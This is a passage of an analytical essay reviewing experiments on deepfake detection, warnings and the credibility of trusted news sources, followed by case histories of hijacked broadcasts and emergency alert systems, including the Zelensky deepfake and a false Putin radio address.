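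Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick measured confusion as well as false belief. They showed 2,005 people in Britain one of three versions of a 2018 BuzzFeed video in which a synthetic Barack Obama insults Trump. One lasted four seconds and contained little more than the insult, another lasted 26 seconds, and the third was the full video, in which the actor Jordan Peele reveals that he is supplying the voice. They report in Good Authority that the two shorter, deceptive versions were no more likely than the full video to convince people that Obama had said it. But about 36% of those who saw a deceptive version could not tell whether it was real, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video.

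The researchers chose which video people watched but couldn't control who felt uncertain, so the link they found between uncertainty and lower trust in news on social media is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the difference between the cuts of the video. The experiment also had no text version, and it tested realism only indirectly, by measuring what happens when an editor removes the reveal from a famous clip.

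### What visible flaws cost a forger

Wegmann and Stevnsborg used a lecture on viruses by an unknown presenter to measure how much flaws reduce belief. In their three studies, all run in 2023, American participants rated how accurate, authentic and believable the lecture was on a scale from 1 to 7.

In the study of purely visual flaws, 333 people saw either the original lecture or a version with a ghostly duplicate image over it. The duplicate lowered the average rating from 6.2 to 5.8. The next study, with 355 people, compared a fainter ghost image, a mild echo on the voice, and sound that lagged a second behind the lips. The ghosted and lagging versions scored lower (5.87 and 5.81) than the echo version (6.22), but none of the three differed reliably from the untouched lecture.

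The remaining study, with 365 people, used real deepfake software. An artificial face or an artificial voice alone did not reliably lower credibility. Together they lowered it from 6.18 to 5.64, about half a standard deviation. Over half of the people who saw the version with both thought it had been digitally altered, compared with 14% of those who saw the original.

A score of 5.64 out of 7 is high for a video that most viewers suspected. On this evidence, a forger who removed every flaw would gain about half a point. The video covered basic virology, which hardly anyone has a motive to lie about, so the gain could be larger for a message that people had reason to doubt. There was also only one video for each version, so a different presenter or script might have produced a different gap.

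People's backgrounds also affect whether they notice a flaw. For *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made two AI videos in which the same woman accuses a local politician of a hit-and-run, once in a British accent and once in an Indian one. Research on accent prejudice led them to expect that participants in the UK would trust the British accent more, but participants found that video less reliable and more likely to be fake. The researchers tentatively suggest that people hear the faults of an artificial voice more easily in an accent they know well. If so, a cloned voice might fool foreigners without fooling the speaker's neighbours.

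### Whether people can still spot a forgery

In recent tests, viewers were only somewhat better than chance at telling real videos from those made with current generators. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults in November 2025. Each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. Overall, participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly.

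This result gives a rough likelihood ratio. The participants favoured almost neither answer overall, so they must have called about 63% of the real clips and 38% of the AI clips real. A real clip was therefore about 1.7 times as likely as an AI clip to be judged real. The dam example assumed a ratio of 2 for a video that anyone could forge. That ratio also depends on how often people fake such an event, so the two aren't quite the same quantity, but both mean that a realistic appearance is weak evidence.

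Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, got a similar overall figure of 60% from 87 viewers who each judged 36 silent clips. Viewers caught 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from a written description. They called real footage real 64% of the time and Veo 3 clips real 57% of the time, a ratio of about 1.1. Each technique had only six clips, so a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted these numbers.

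In the study by Sarfraz and colleagues, viewers answered "AI" for slightly under half of all the clips, so the averages don't support the paper's conclusion that people generally lean towards assuming a video is synthetic. Viewers did lean that way on real nature footage, which they classified correctly only 48% of the time. People may have learned to distrust videos of landscapes.

The gap between these results and the 86% that Groh and colleagues recorded is weak evidence that forgeries have become harder to catch. The recent clips had no sound, and Groh's participants scored only 64% on silent video without subtitles. The recent clips also showed ordinary scenes, whereas Groh's showed Trump and Biden, and many people know how they talk and move. The drop from 83% to 72% after the switch to cloned voices is better evidence, because little else changed.

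People may find fake still images harder to spot than fake videos. *Is this real?* reports that people beat a detection algorithm at spotting deepfake videos but had trouble with images, which they tended to accept as real. Eye-tracking gives no sign that people notice more than they report. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), 40 viewers watched 80 clips, half of them AI-generated, and their gaze patterns did not differ between real and synthetic clips.

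People know roughly how bad they are at telling whether a clip is human-made. Xue's participants predicted that they would get 62% right, almost exactly what they achieved, although on average they ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to other people. Their overconfidence about individual clips was more worrying. Participants who were surer than their accuracy justified were more inclined to call clips human-made and more willing to share them with family or friends. The study measured overconfidence and willingness to share at the same time, so it can't establish that overconfidence causes sharing.

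### When viewers do not expect a fake

Asking people to detect deepfakes warns them that some of the clips are fake, a warning they would not get in daily life. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, a 2023 experiment, people who saw one deepfake among five videos were no more likely to notice anything odd than people who saw only authentic ones. When the researchers announced that at least one video was fake, 21.6% of participants selected only the deepfake, and nearly half selected more than one video.

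In one experiment, Groh and colleagues also removed the prompt and asked 200 people only what came to mind. Participants voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the deepfake videos, 13.0% of the fake audio clips, 7.3% of the fake transcripts and about 6% of the genuine videos. Even without the prompt, people were still warier of fake video than of fake text. But they voiced no suspicion about roughly two-thirds of the fake videos, including some they might have caught in a test. Some participants could have had doubts that they didn't write down.

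Hameleers and colleagues took the same approach with 601 Americans in July 2022, and their results suggest that what the speaker says matters more than how the video looks. A visual effects specialist made three deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi from the same footage. In the plausible one, she called for the parties to come closer together, much as she had in real life. In the other two, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. Asked for their thoughts about the video, 69.6% of those who saw the plausible version treated it as authentic, compared with 38.5% of those who saw an implausible one.

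The footage was equally good in all three versions, so the 31-point difference came from the script. Signs of manipulation made up 41.8% of the reasons people gave for doubting the implausible versions, but only 15.6% for the plausible one. Many people seem to start looking for odd lip movements only after the speaker has said something odd. Those who doubted the plausible version mostly thought that the real Pelosi was being insincere, and one said she looked as if someone had forced her to make the video at gunpoint.

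In March 2024, the news presenter Jonny Gould posted a fake recording of what he said was a conversation in which Sudan's General al-Burhan ordered soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) found that only 10.3% of the comments raised the possibility of AI. Most commenters distrusted the recording, but mainly because its message conflicted with their politics.

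These results help explain why the small gap between video and text in Barari's survey doesn't prove that realism is harmless. A video's resemblance to the world could make people believe it more while its visible flaws make them believe it less, leaving only a small gap. Better software removes the flaws and keeps the resemblance. Genuine recordings suggest how large the resulting increase in belief could be. In Groh's experiment with cloned voices, participants recognised real speeches as real about 12 points more often on video than in transcripts. Video might add about as much to the belief in a flawless forgery of a plausible speech, and perhaps more among people who were not on their guard.

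The surveys also didn't include a trusted channel. Of the four combinations in the opening comparison, they cover only crude and realistic forgeries on an open channel, where the multiplier and plain-text versions need not differ. Someone watching the evening news has little reason to wonder whether the pictures are fake, so a survey of wary volunteers can't measure how much realistic pictures would add to a forgery's effect on her.

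But realism may not add to the danger in that setting, since the newsreader's words alone may convince the viewer. A better test would give people a current forgery and a matching text, both under the name of an outlet they trust, without hinting that either is fake. None of these experiments did that, although those that varied the outlet's name came closer.

### Influence that outlasts a warning

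Several recent experiments show that a realistic video keeps much of its influence even when people know it is fake, so realism doesn't work only by making people think a video is genuine. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made deepfakes in which invented people confess to something. In two experiments, with 175 and 275 participants, a local official admits to taking a bribe. In another, with 223 participants, a vegan influencer admits to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that someone had flagged this particular video as a deepfake.

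The larger bribery experiment shows the pattern most clearly. Participants rated guilt on a scale from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). Those who saw a version with the confession drowned out by noise gave an average rating of −0.29. Those who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, almost the same as the 2.18 for a real recording by an actor. With the specific warning, the deepfake's average fell to 0.62, so the warning removed a little over 60% of the deepfake's effect.

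Some participants no doubt ignored the warning, but across the three experiments, about half of those who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that the person was guilty.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the fictional setting may account for part of this. The official doesn't exist, so participants may have treated the video as part of a story to interpret, much as film audiences judge a character guilty without thinking the crime took place. Spearing and colleagues reduced this problem by giving participants a written account of the accident before the accusation and including other questions to disguise the study's purpose. In their two experiments, with 1,250 people each, the warning again lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but the ratings stayed well above those from people who had read only the written account.

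*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports a similar effect in an experiment with more than 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands. In 2021, they watched either a genuine speech or a deepfake in which Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma attacked immigrants. Most found the deepfakes hard to believe, but their opinion of the politician still fell, especially if they had supported him or her. Fact-checks made people believe the deepfakes even less but did not repair the reputations. The damage had largely faded by the end of the week.

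None of this shows that realism makes the influence last. Psychologists have long known that written falsehoods also continue to affect people's reasoning after a correction, and neither warning study included a written version of its confession or accusation. The lasting influence still matters for a hijacked broadcast, because it suggests that the station's denial would not undo all the harm.

Warnings also make genuine recordings less credible, even though no forgery can look more real. When Clark and Lewandowsky falsely labelled the real bribery video a deepfake, the share of people who found the official guilty because of it fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany real footage of American politicians slurring their words. Some participants then read a short statement in which the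 politician falsely claimed the video was a deepfake, while others read an apology. Those who read the false claim were more likely to think the video was manipulated, and they rated the politician a better leader.

In their second experiment, Spearing and colleagues added a voiceover that introduced the accuser as either a respected doctor or a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The introduction did not affect whether people thought the video was fake, but it changed their ratings of the politician's guilt more than the deepfake warning did.

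## Experiments on who the message comes from

Since the 1950s, psychologists have run experiments that keep a message the same and change who it seems to come from. Spearing and colleagues did this by introducing an accuser as a doctor to some people and as a convicted fraudster to others. The results of such experiments range from large effects to none. Much of the difference depends on whether people learn anything from knowing the source that they couldn't already guess from the message.

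### How long a trusted name keeps its effect

The classic experiment is *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (1951), by the Yale psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss. They gave students articles on four disputed questions, including whether anyone could yet build a nuclear-powered submarine. They attributed the submarine article to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer for some students and to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* for others. Averaged over the four topics, trusted sources produced a net shift of opinion in more than 20% of cases, and distrusted sources in fewer than 10%. Students learned about as many facts from distrusted sources as from trusted ones, so the source's name affected their opinions more than how much they learned.

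Four weeks later, the gap had disappeared because agreement with the trusted sources had fallen and agreement with the distrusted ones had risen. Psychologists call this delayed rise the sleeper effect. Hovland and Weiss thought that people remember what they read but stop connecting it with who wrote it. Herbert Kelman and Hovland found evidence for this explanation in 1953. When they reminded students of the speaker they had heard three weeks earlier, the difference in agreement between trusted and distrusted speakers came back.

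Later researchers had trouble reproducing the sleeper effect. Anthony Pratkanis and colleagues reported in 1988 that it appears reliably if people learn that a source is untrustworthy only after they have taken in the message. A hijacked broadcast nearly meets that condition, because viewers hear the report first and learn later that an intruder sent it. Some may remember the report longer than the denial. This hardly matters for a false missile warning, which people act on within minutes, but it matters more for a false story about a bank or a politician, which can influence people for weeks.

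### Why naming the publisher often changes nothing

*Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (Dias, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) reports the result that most challenges the channel view. In July 2017, the researchers showed 562 Americans 24 political headlines from real websites, half of them false, laid out as Facebook posts. Some participants saw no publisher, some saw the website's address in small grey type, and others saw both the address and a large banner with the publisher's logo. Showing the publisher had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the headlines were or whether they would share them. The researchers then compared the grey type with the banner among 1,845 people and again found no difference.

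Dias and colleagues also looked into why publishers' names had so little effect, and their answer weakens the case that a captured name would be of little use to a forger. They asked another 250 people how much they trusted the publishers. Trust in a publisher correlated at 0.73 with how accurate its headline seemed to people who didn't know where it came from. In other words, readers could already tell from a headline roughly what sort of site had published it, so the name gave them little new information. A larger set of 600 headlines from 60 outlets showed the same pattern more weakly, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.43 in two samples.

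On this account, a publisher's name should matter when readers' trust in the publisher conflicts with the headline's plausibility. To test this, the researchers asked 2,007 people to rate headlines with or without the publisher's web address in bold type underneath. The address lowered ratings of plausible headlines from distrusted sites and raised ratings of implausible headlines from mainstream outlets. It made little difference to other headlines.

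For the mainstream headlines, the correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of adding the address was −0.37. Chance explains some of this, because a headline that happened to get low ratings without the address would tend to get higher ones with it. But each headline had roughly 120 ratings in each group, so chance probably isn't the main cause.

A hijacker often sends implausible messages through a trusted publisher's channel. Such messages are rare in ordinary news, and Dias and colleagues found few among their 600 headlines, so an average over ordinary headlines is weak evidence about a hijack. The finding is also consistent with the dam example, in which the trusted channel's report mattered so much because the viewer would otherwise have thought a collapse very unlikely.

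The evidence on hijacks is still indirect, because the mainstream outlets had really published those headlines, and an odd newspaper headline is usually far less odd than an announcement that war has begun. The researchers report the boost as a pattern across headlines, not as a single figure, so it is hard to say how much more people would believe a particular lie if it came under a trusted name.

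In the same experiments, the researchers left out headlines from Channel 24 News, a fake-news site. Many participants had thought it was trustworthy, apparently based on little more than its name.

### Studies that find an effect

Vaccari, Chadwick and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility as a Double-Edged Sword*, added the branding of a trusted source, BBC News, to false messages that the BBC had never published. They asked 2,580 WhatsApp users in the UK to imagine that a relative, friend or acquaintance had sent them a news item about climate change or voter identification. The item was either true or false, and it came with or without the BBC News logo, web address and a link. One false version predicted that the Sun's natural cycle would cool the Earth by 2°C this century. Participants rated the message's accuracy from 0 (definitely false) to 4 (definitely true).

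| Message | No source | BBC News label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1.65 | 1.89 | +0.24 |
| True | 1.84 | 2.01 | +0.17 |

Overall, the label raised ratings by 0.20, a little under a fifth of a standard deviation. That effect is small, but being true raised ratings by only 0.16, and a false message with the label scored about as well as a true one without it. False messages gained slightly more from the label than true ones. The difference is well within the range of chance, though it is in the direction one would expect if names matter most for claims that people doubt.

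Even with the label, the average rating of a false message stayed just below 2, which meant "not sure". The label also made people less inclined to ask the sender for more information (1.55 against 1.78, again on a scale from 0 to 4). It did not clearly affect whether they would share the message or look it up. If people ask fewer questions in real conversations too, a borrowed logo could delay a correction as well as make the message more believable.

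Aslett, Godel and colleagues (2021), in *Testing The Effect of Information on Discerning the Veracity of News*, tested people on new articles because they might already know whether an old story was true. On ten days in early 2020 they picked the most popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and 7,274 Americans judged them within 48 hours of publication. Some read the full article on its own website and others read the same words as plain text. Seeing the website raised the share who called mainstream articles true by 4.3 percentage points, from roughly 74%, and lowered the share who called low-quality articles true by 7 points. A site's design may have contributed to these differences, as well as its name.

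When people saw only the headline and opening summary, the boost for mainstream outlets disappeared, but the penalty for low-quality sites was still 6 points. Kim, Moravec and Dennis found a similar imbalance in *Combating Fake News on Social Media with Source Ratings* (2019), where low ratings of a source's past reliability changed people's belief in its articles more than high ratings did.

A trusted outlet's name may add little in these studies because people already believe most of what mainstream outlets publish. It could add more to a report that its audience would reject from anyone else. But the imbalance could also mean that people readily dismiss sources they distrust yet still hesitate to accept a strange claim from one they trust, which would make a hijacked channel less effective. None of these studies put false stories under a trusted outlet's name, so they can't distinguish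 between the two explanations.

Trust in a source also depends on the reader. For *Processing political misinformation* (2017), Swire, Berinsky and colleagues showed Americans true and false statements that Donald Trump had made, sometimes with his name attached. Republicans who supported him believed the statements more when they saw his name, and Democrats believed them less. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment in Hong Kong by Tsang (2021), in which a story about the policing of protests was attributed to a pro-opposition newspaper, an online forum or no source. Overall, the source did not affect whether people thought the story was false, but seeing the opposition newspaper's name did affect government-leaning participants' judgments.

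Dias and colleagues found no such partisan effect, even for a headline from Fox News, which Trump's supporters trusted and Hillary Clinton's distrusted. But they tested only one Fox News headline, and it was true. If partisan trust does matter, a captured channel's value to a forger depends on how many of the people the forger wants to persuade are in its audience. A hijacked party newspaper would mostly reach people who already agree with it, while an air-raid app has users from every party, who all have the same reason to hope it is accurate.

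More recently, researchers have tested whether people trust a machine's verdict more than an institution's. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), Hoq, Facciani and Weninger had 1,000 people rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. A control group saw no label. Other groups saw a label from GroundNews, which classifies coverage as leaning left, centre or right; a reversed version of that label; or ChatGPT's assessment of whether the headline was accurate.

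The GroundNews labels raised average accuracy ratings the most, with ChatGPT's assessments close behind, although the paper's title suggests otherwise. ChatGPT's effect was more even across the political spectrum. GroundNews labels persuaded conservatives less than others, and readers discounted them when the headline's politics didn't match their own. Participants raised their ratings when ChatGPT called a headline accurate and lowered them when it called one inaccurate. The number of likes and shares shown with a headline had no significant effect.

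The comparison is uneven, because readers learn much more about a headline's truth from being told it is inaccurate than from being told it leans left. An anonymous human's verdict on accuracy might have worked as well as ChatGPT's, but no group saw one. Neither label named the headline's publisher, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot's verdict would influence readers more than the BBC's name. It does suggest that people give some weight to a chatbot's judgement. If so, a chatbot is itself a trusted channel that someone might try to compromise.

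The experiment is also weaker evidence of partisanship than it appears. Moderates gave much higher ratings to headlines that matched their politics, but those were the centrist headlines, which liberals and conservatives also rated highest.

### Trusted names on forged pictures

All of these studies used written claims, but Shen, Kasra and colleagues (2018) tested forged photographs in *Fake images*. They used six pictures, all made by editing or combining real photographs, so they are cheapfakes as defined earlier. One showed a collapsed bridge in China and another a mouse with a cat's head. The researchers made 28 versions of each post, crediting the picture to the *New York Times*, BuzzFeed, Bill Gates or an unknown person. In some versions, another person or organisation had reshared the post. Each of the 3,476 participants saw one post and rated the picture's credibility on a scale from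 1 to 7.

The trustworthiness of the source, the trustworthiness of whoever had reshared the picture, and the number of likes made no significant difference to people's ratings. With so many participants, an average effect of more than about a fifth of a point would almost certainly have shown up. Ratings depended much more on which picture people saw, with averages from 1.8 for the mouse to 4.7 for the bridge. People who knew more about photo editing and the internet were more sceptical, while those who agreed with the cause a picture seemed to support were less so.

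Participants may not have noticed the names, in which case the names couldn't have affected what they believed. Shen and colleagues didn't check, and they suspect that people who were earning 25 cents for the task rushed through it. They also point out that many people may look at pictures online the same way. The result therefore suggests that a logo may have little effect in a busy feed, but it applies much less to someone who has deliberately turned on the evening news.

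The experiment can't test the multiplier version of the claim either, that a trusted name makes good workmanship more valuable. The six pictures differed in subject as well as workmanship, and the cat-headed mouse presumably did badly because of what it showed. The researchers would have needed a crude and a polished picture of the same event.

Experiments on realism, in turn, leave out the influence of the source. Wegmann and Stevnsborg used an unknown presenter and a neutral background for their virus lecture to keep a source's reputation and studio branding from influencing the ratings. An artificial face and voice together lowered credibility by about half a standard deviation, more than twice as much as the BBC label raised the credibility of a WhatsApp message.

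At face value, this counts against the channel-first version, which holds that the channel matters more than realism. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different messages, scales and countries, and a label is not the same as control of a channel. Still, people who hold the channel-first view can't cite these experiments as proof.

### What a logo on a survey screen leaves out

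People trust a broadcaster partly because they assume someone there has checked the story. A BBC logo in a forwarded message is poor evidence of that, since anyone can paste one in. A sensible WhatsApp user would therefore trust the message less than the same words on the BBC's website. The effect Vaccari and colleagues found may be small partly because people understand this. They estimated the effect of impersonating a channel, and a message sent through a compromised channel could have a considerably larger effect.

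The experiments also leave out habit. Someone who has gone to a shelter after dozens of alerts from the same app may go again without considering whether this one is real. In a survey, the alert or article comes from a stranger, and the participant's only task is to judge it. Vaccari and colleagues kept participants on the page with the message for at least 30 seconds, and Shen and colleagues did the same with the picture. That is a long time to consider a forwarded message, and it could be most of the time available during a missile warning.

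Live delivery puts pressure on a viewer in other ways. A report that is still unfolding gives her something new to absorb before she has finished thinking about the last claim. She also knows that other people are watching at the same time, and if her neighbours start leaving, their reaction may look like confirmation even though they may be reacting to the same false report.

Participants in these experiments also risked nothing by doubting a message. Outside the laboratory, people may obey an alarm they barely believe, so a compromised alert app could prompt a large response even if its name increased belief no more than the BBC label did.

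Surveys can also exaggerate the influence of a source, because they show people a single message with the publisher's name in plain sight and ask them to consider it. Vaccari and colleagues note that people who come across news through search engines and social media often don't remember where it came from. These experiments may therefore overestimate how much a stolen logo adds to the influence of a clip that people scroll past, though they probably underestimate what a hijacked alarm system could do.

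### The missing experiment

None of these studies varied both a trusted outlet's name and the realism of a forgery. The literature is scattered, so such a study may exist, but without it the three versions of the claim remain largely untested in the laboratory.

In the basic design, researchers would write a false report and present it as text, as a crude AI video and as the best video that current software can make. Half of the participants would see it from an outlet they trust and half from an unknown account. The researchers would not tell participants in advance that the study was about fakes, and would ask them afterwards where the report came from, to check whether they had noticed the source. They would need several reports, from the routine to the startling, because the effect of a source's name seems to depend on how plausible the message is. They would also need matching true reports,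 in case a trusted name made people accept everything.

The main test of the channel-first version would be whether the crude video from the trusted outlet convinced more people than the best video from the unknown account. To help distinguish the other two versions, researchers could measure how many more people the best video convinced than plain text did for each source.

This would still test only logos. To include habit, researchers could run a small local app that posts accurate notices about buses and road closures for a few months. Once people relied on it, the app could send a single harmless false notice, such as a footbridge closure, with or without a convincing AI picture. A comparison group would get the same notice from a stranger. The researchers could then record who took another route, which is a better measure of trust than a rating from 1 to 7. Participants would have to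 consent to occasional false notices, which would make them somewhat warier than the users of a real app.

Either version would need many participants. Suppose that a trusted name raises belief by a fifth of a standard deviation, about as much as the BBC label did. In the simplest design, with two sources and two levels of realism, researchers would need about 800 people for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. For the multiplier version, they would have to measure a difference between two effects, which is harder. If realism added a fifth of a standard deviation more under the trusted name than under the unknown one, they would need about 3,100 people for the same chance of detecting it. If it added only a tenth of a standard deviation more, they would need about 12,600.

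## Hijacked broadcasts and alert systems

Unlike the surveys, real hijacks reach people who chose to tune in and who may suffer serious consequences if they ignore a true warning. Outsiders have been breaking into broadcasts for decades, and since 2022 some of them have used AI forgeries. The cases show fairly well what a forger can do with a captured channel, but whether the audience believed the forgery is usually guesswork because hardly anyone has asked them.

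### Where intruders get in

A programme passes through several systems between the studio and the home, and intruders have entered at all of them. A radio or internet link carries the programme to the transmitter. Satellite channels send it up from a ground station, and cable companies, streaming services or set-top boxes may deliver it to the screen. Some intruders drowned out the real signal with a stronger one or tampered with equipment on site, while others logged in over the internet. They hijack radio more often than television, partly because many radio stations relay another station's signal. In November 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission warned that intruders had taken over devices linking some radio studios to their transmitters and played false alert tones and obscene material.

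Attackers can also enter alert systems through the equipment that American stations keep to interrupt programmes automatically when officials issue a warning. They can enter alert apps through the servers or through the control panel from which operators send messages.

The entry point determines how much the intruder controls. Someone who reaches only the news ticker software can put words at the bottom of a genuine programme. Someone who overrides the signal to a transmitter controls the whole picture and sound, but only for the homes that transmitter serves. An intruder at the control panel of an alert app may reach millions of phones at once but probably can't show a video. For the multiplier version, a channel is fully captured only if the intruder controls everything the audience sees and hears on it.

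### Hijackers who wanted people to notice

The best-known early hijacks used real channels to broadcast content that was obviously not the station's own. In November 1977, a speaker calling himself Vrillon, of the Ashtar Galactic Command, replaced the sound of a news bulletin on Southern Television in England and spent six minutes warning humanity of a coming disaster. In April 1986, John MacDougall, a satellite dish dealer who also worked at a ground station in Florida, interrupted a film on the American channel HBO for four or five minutes with a text complaining about the subscription price, signed "Captain Midnight". In November 1987, a still-unidentified man in a mask of the television character Max Headroom appeared on two Chicago stations, for about 25 seconds on one and almost 90 on the other.

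Many political hijackers have been just as open. In 1985 four Polish astronomers used a home computer to superimpose slogans for the Solidarity labour movement on state television in Toruń. They wanted to reach the station's audience and did not care whether viewers trusted the station. If anything, their message depended on viewers realising that the government had not approved it.

Attempts to deceive are harder to find. In 1966 an 18-year-old in the Soviet city of Kaluga reportedly announced on the air that nuclear war with the United States had broken out. It is not known how many listeners believed him.

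### The Czech mushroom cloud

On the morning of Sunday 17 June 2007, the Czech public channel ČT2 was showing its usual live footage from mountain weather cameras. The art group Ztohoven had tampered with the feed from a camera in the Krkonoše range and added a computer-generated nuclear explosion. Viewers saw a flash on the horizon, then a mushroom cloud rising over the hills.

This was a good forgery for its time, and much of its credibility came from the channel. The landscape, the camera movement and the broadcaster's on-screen graphics were all genuine, so the artists had to forge only the explosion. A weather camera also has no presenter whose honesty a viewer might doubt. If realism and a captured channel multiply each other's effects, the effect here should have been large.

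No mass panic followed. The programme aired early on a Sunday, the explosion lasted only moments, and no newsreader broke in to confirm it. Anyone who switched to another channel would have found normal programmes. Prosecutors charged members of the group with spreading a false alarm, but a court acquitted them in 2008, after the National Gallery in Prague had given Ztohoven a prize for young artists.

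The case is weak evidence against the idea that a convincing picture on a trusted channel is enough to cause serious harm. Nobody surveyed the viewers, so it is unknown how many were briefly frightened.

### The zombie alerts

The American hijacks of February 2013 were the reverse of the Czech case, with an absurd message in a flawless official format. On 11 February the tones of the Emergency Alert System interrupted programmes on KRTV in Great Falls, Montana, and a voice announced that corpses had climbed out of their graves and were attacking people. Intruders sent similar warnings through stations in Michigan and New Mexico. They had reached the alert equipment over the internet, and some stations had never changed the manufacturer's password.

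The message used the tones and scrolling text of a real emergency alert, but police in Great Falls reported only a handful of calls from people asking whether it was true. KRTV soon told viewers that someone had broken into its system and that there was no emergency. The number of calls is a poor measure of belief, since people who believed the warning about zombies might not have called, but nothing suggests that many people took it seriously.

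The television station WKBT in La Crosse, Wisconsin, broadcast the Montana hoax to its viewers without anyone breaking into its systems. The hosts of a radio show had played a recording of the hoax, and the tones in the recording set off the station's alert equipment. People could dismiss a zombie invasion as ridiculous, but the equipment relayed alerts automatically based on their format and had no means of judging their content.

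### The Zelensky deepfake

People often conflate two incidents when they describe the most famous case of an AI forgery on a hacked channel. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers inserted a message into the ticker of Ukraine 24's live broadcast. The message, which was only text, attributed to President Zelensky a call for Ukrainians to stop fighting and give up their weapons.

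The deepfake showed Zelensky at a lectern telling his soldiers to surrender. Reports at the time placed the video, or a still from it, on the hacked websites of Ukraine 24 and of Segodnya, a news outlet in the same media group. The video also spread on Telegram, Facebook and the Russian network VKontakte. The forgery was poor, with a head that looked too large for the body and sharper than its surroundings, and many Ukrainians thought the voice sounded wrong.

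Two weeks earlier, on 2 March, the Ukrainian government's Centre for Strategic Communications had warned the public that Russia might release a deepfake of Zelensky announcing a surrender. When the forged video came out, Zelensky replied the same day with his own video, calling the forgery a childish provocation and telling Russian soldiers to lay down their arms and go home. Ukraine 24 confirmed that hackers had attacked it, and the large American platforms began removing copies of the forgery.

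Viewers probably trusted the channel. Ukraine 24 was part of the joint news broadcast that the main television groups set up after the invasion, and in a May 2022 poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, 69% of Ukrainians said they trusted that broadcast. Yet there is no record of any unit surrendering because of either message.

The deepfake may have failed because of the warning or because it was crude, but the attack had other weaknesses too. Zelensky had spent three weeks refusing to surrender, so the message was implausible whatever it looked like. He was also alive, free and able to answer on camera. A better video would still have had to overcome all of this. The ticker had none of the video's visual flaws and also achieved nothing obvious, which is mild evidence that plain text on a captured channel is not always enough.

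In the best-known study of reactions, published in *PLOS ONE* in 2023, John Twomey and colleagues analyzed 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the war from the first seven months of 2022. Much of the misinformation they found consisted of people calling genuine footage fake. Some users even believed that world leaders had died and been replaced by deepfakes. The study is evidence that talk of deepfakes can make people doubt real recordings. But it didn't examine the Ukrainian audience, so it can't show how many people who saw the ticker or visited the hacked sites believed that Zelensky had given up.

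### False alarms and a false Putin on Russian radio

In February 2023, hackers targeted Russian stations, and listeners and viewers in several regions and in annexed Crimea heard false air-raid warnings, some of which told them to take shelter at once. The Ministry of Emergency Situations said hackers had broken into servers, but the newspaper *Vedomosti* reported that they had imitated the signal of a satellite belonging to a Gazprom company, according to The Insider's *Hackers send nuclear attack alerts to app users in Russia and Ukraine* (2026). Outsiders may not know which system intruders entered, even in a large public incident.

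On 5 June 2023, stations in the Russian border regions of Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov broadcast what sounded like an emergency address by Vladimir Putin. The voice said Ukrainian troops had invaded, declared martial law in three border regions, announced a general mobilisation and urged residents to move deeper into Russia. The radio station Mir said intruders had controlled its signal for nearly 40 minutes, which is exceptionally long for a hijack. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said Putin had given no such address and the authorities had restored control.

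This message was far more plausible than Zelensky's faked surrender. Armed groups based in Ukraine had been raiding the Belgorod region for two weeks, and many residents had fled shelling in the border town of Shebekino. Listeners had reason to expect bad news, and radio stations do carry emergency addresses by the president.

Many reports called the voice a deepfake, and cloning it with AI would have been easy by then. But an impersonator could have recorded the speech, or an editor could have assembled parts of it from real addresses. No widely cited forensic analysis settles the question, so the use of AI is probable but unconfirmed. How the hackers made the voice made little difference to listeners at the time.

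There were no reports afterward of an exodus or a rush to enlistment offices. That is surprising if a believable voice on a captured station is as dangerous as the multiplier version implies. Perhaps few people were listening, or those who were checked other stations and heard nothing about it. Some may well have packed a bag, but journalists who would notice blocked roads would not notice a family that got ready to leave and then changed its mind.

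### The AI newsreader

In December 2023, people in the United Arab Emirates watching television through set-top boxes saw a notice that read, "We have no choice but to hack to deliver this message to you." A newsreader, apparently made with AI, then introduced pictures that supposedly showed Palestinians killed and injured in Gaza. The hack also affected viewers in Britain and Canada. Microsoft attributed the operation to a group linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards and said it was the first Iranian influence operation it had detected in which AI was a key part of the message.

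Some of the interrupted streams were of well-known foreign channels such as the BBC, but the hackers did not break into the broadcasters' own studios or transmitters. In October 2024 the FBI, the US Treasury and Israel's National Cyber Directorate said that the group had gained access to an American company that streams television over the internet. The company's customers may not have known its name.

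The newsreader also wasn't a forgery in the way the false Putin was, because it didn't impersonate a real presenter and the opening notice attributed the broadcast to hackers. AI gave the group a cheap presenter for its propaganda, a role a hired actor could have filled. Nobody has published figures on how many viewers saw the interruption, how long each of them saw it or whether it changed any opinions. The case is evidence that AI can help a hijacker fill airtime, but not that it makes a hijack more deceptive.

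### Iranian state television

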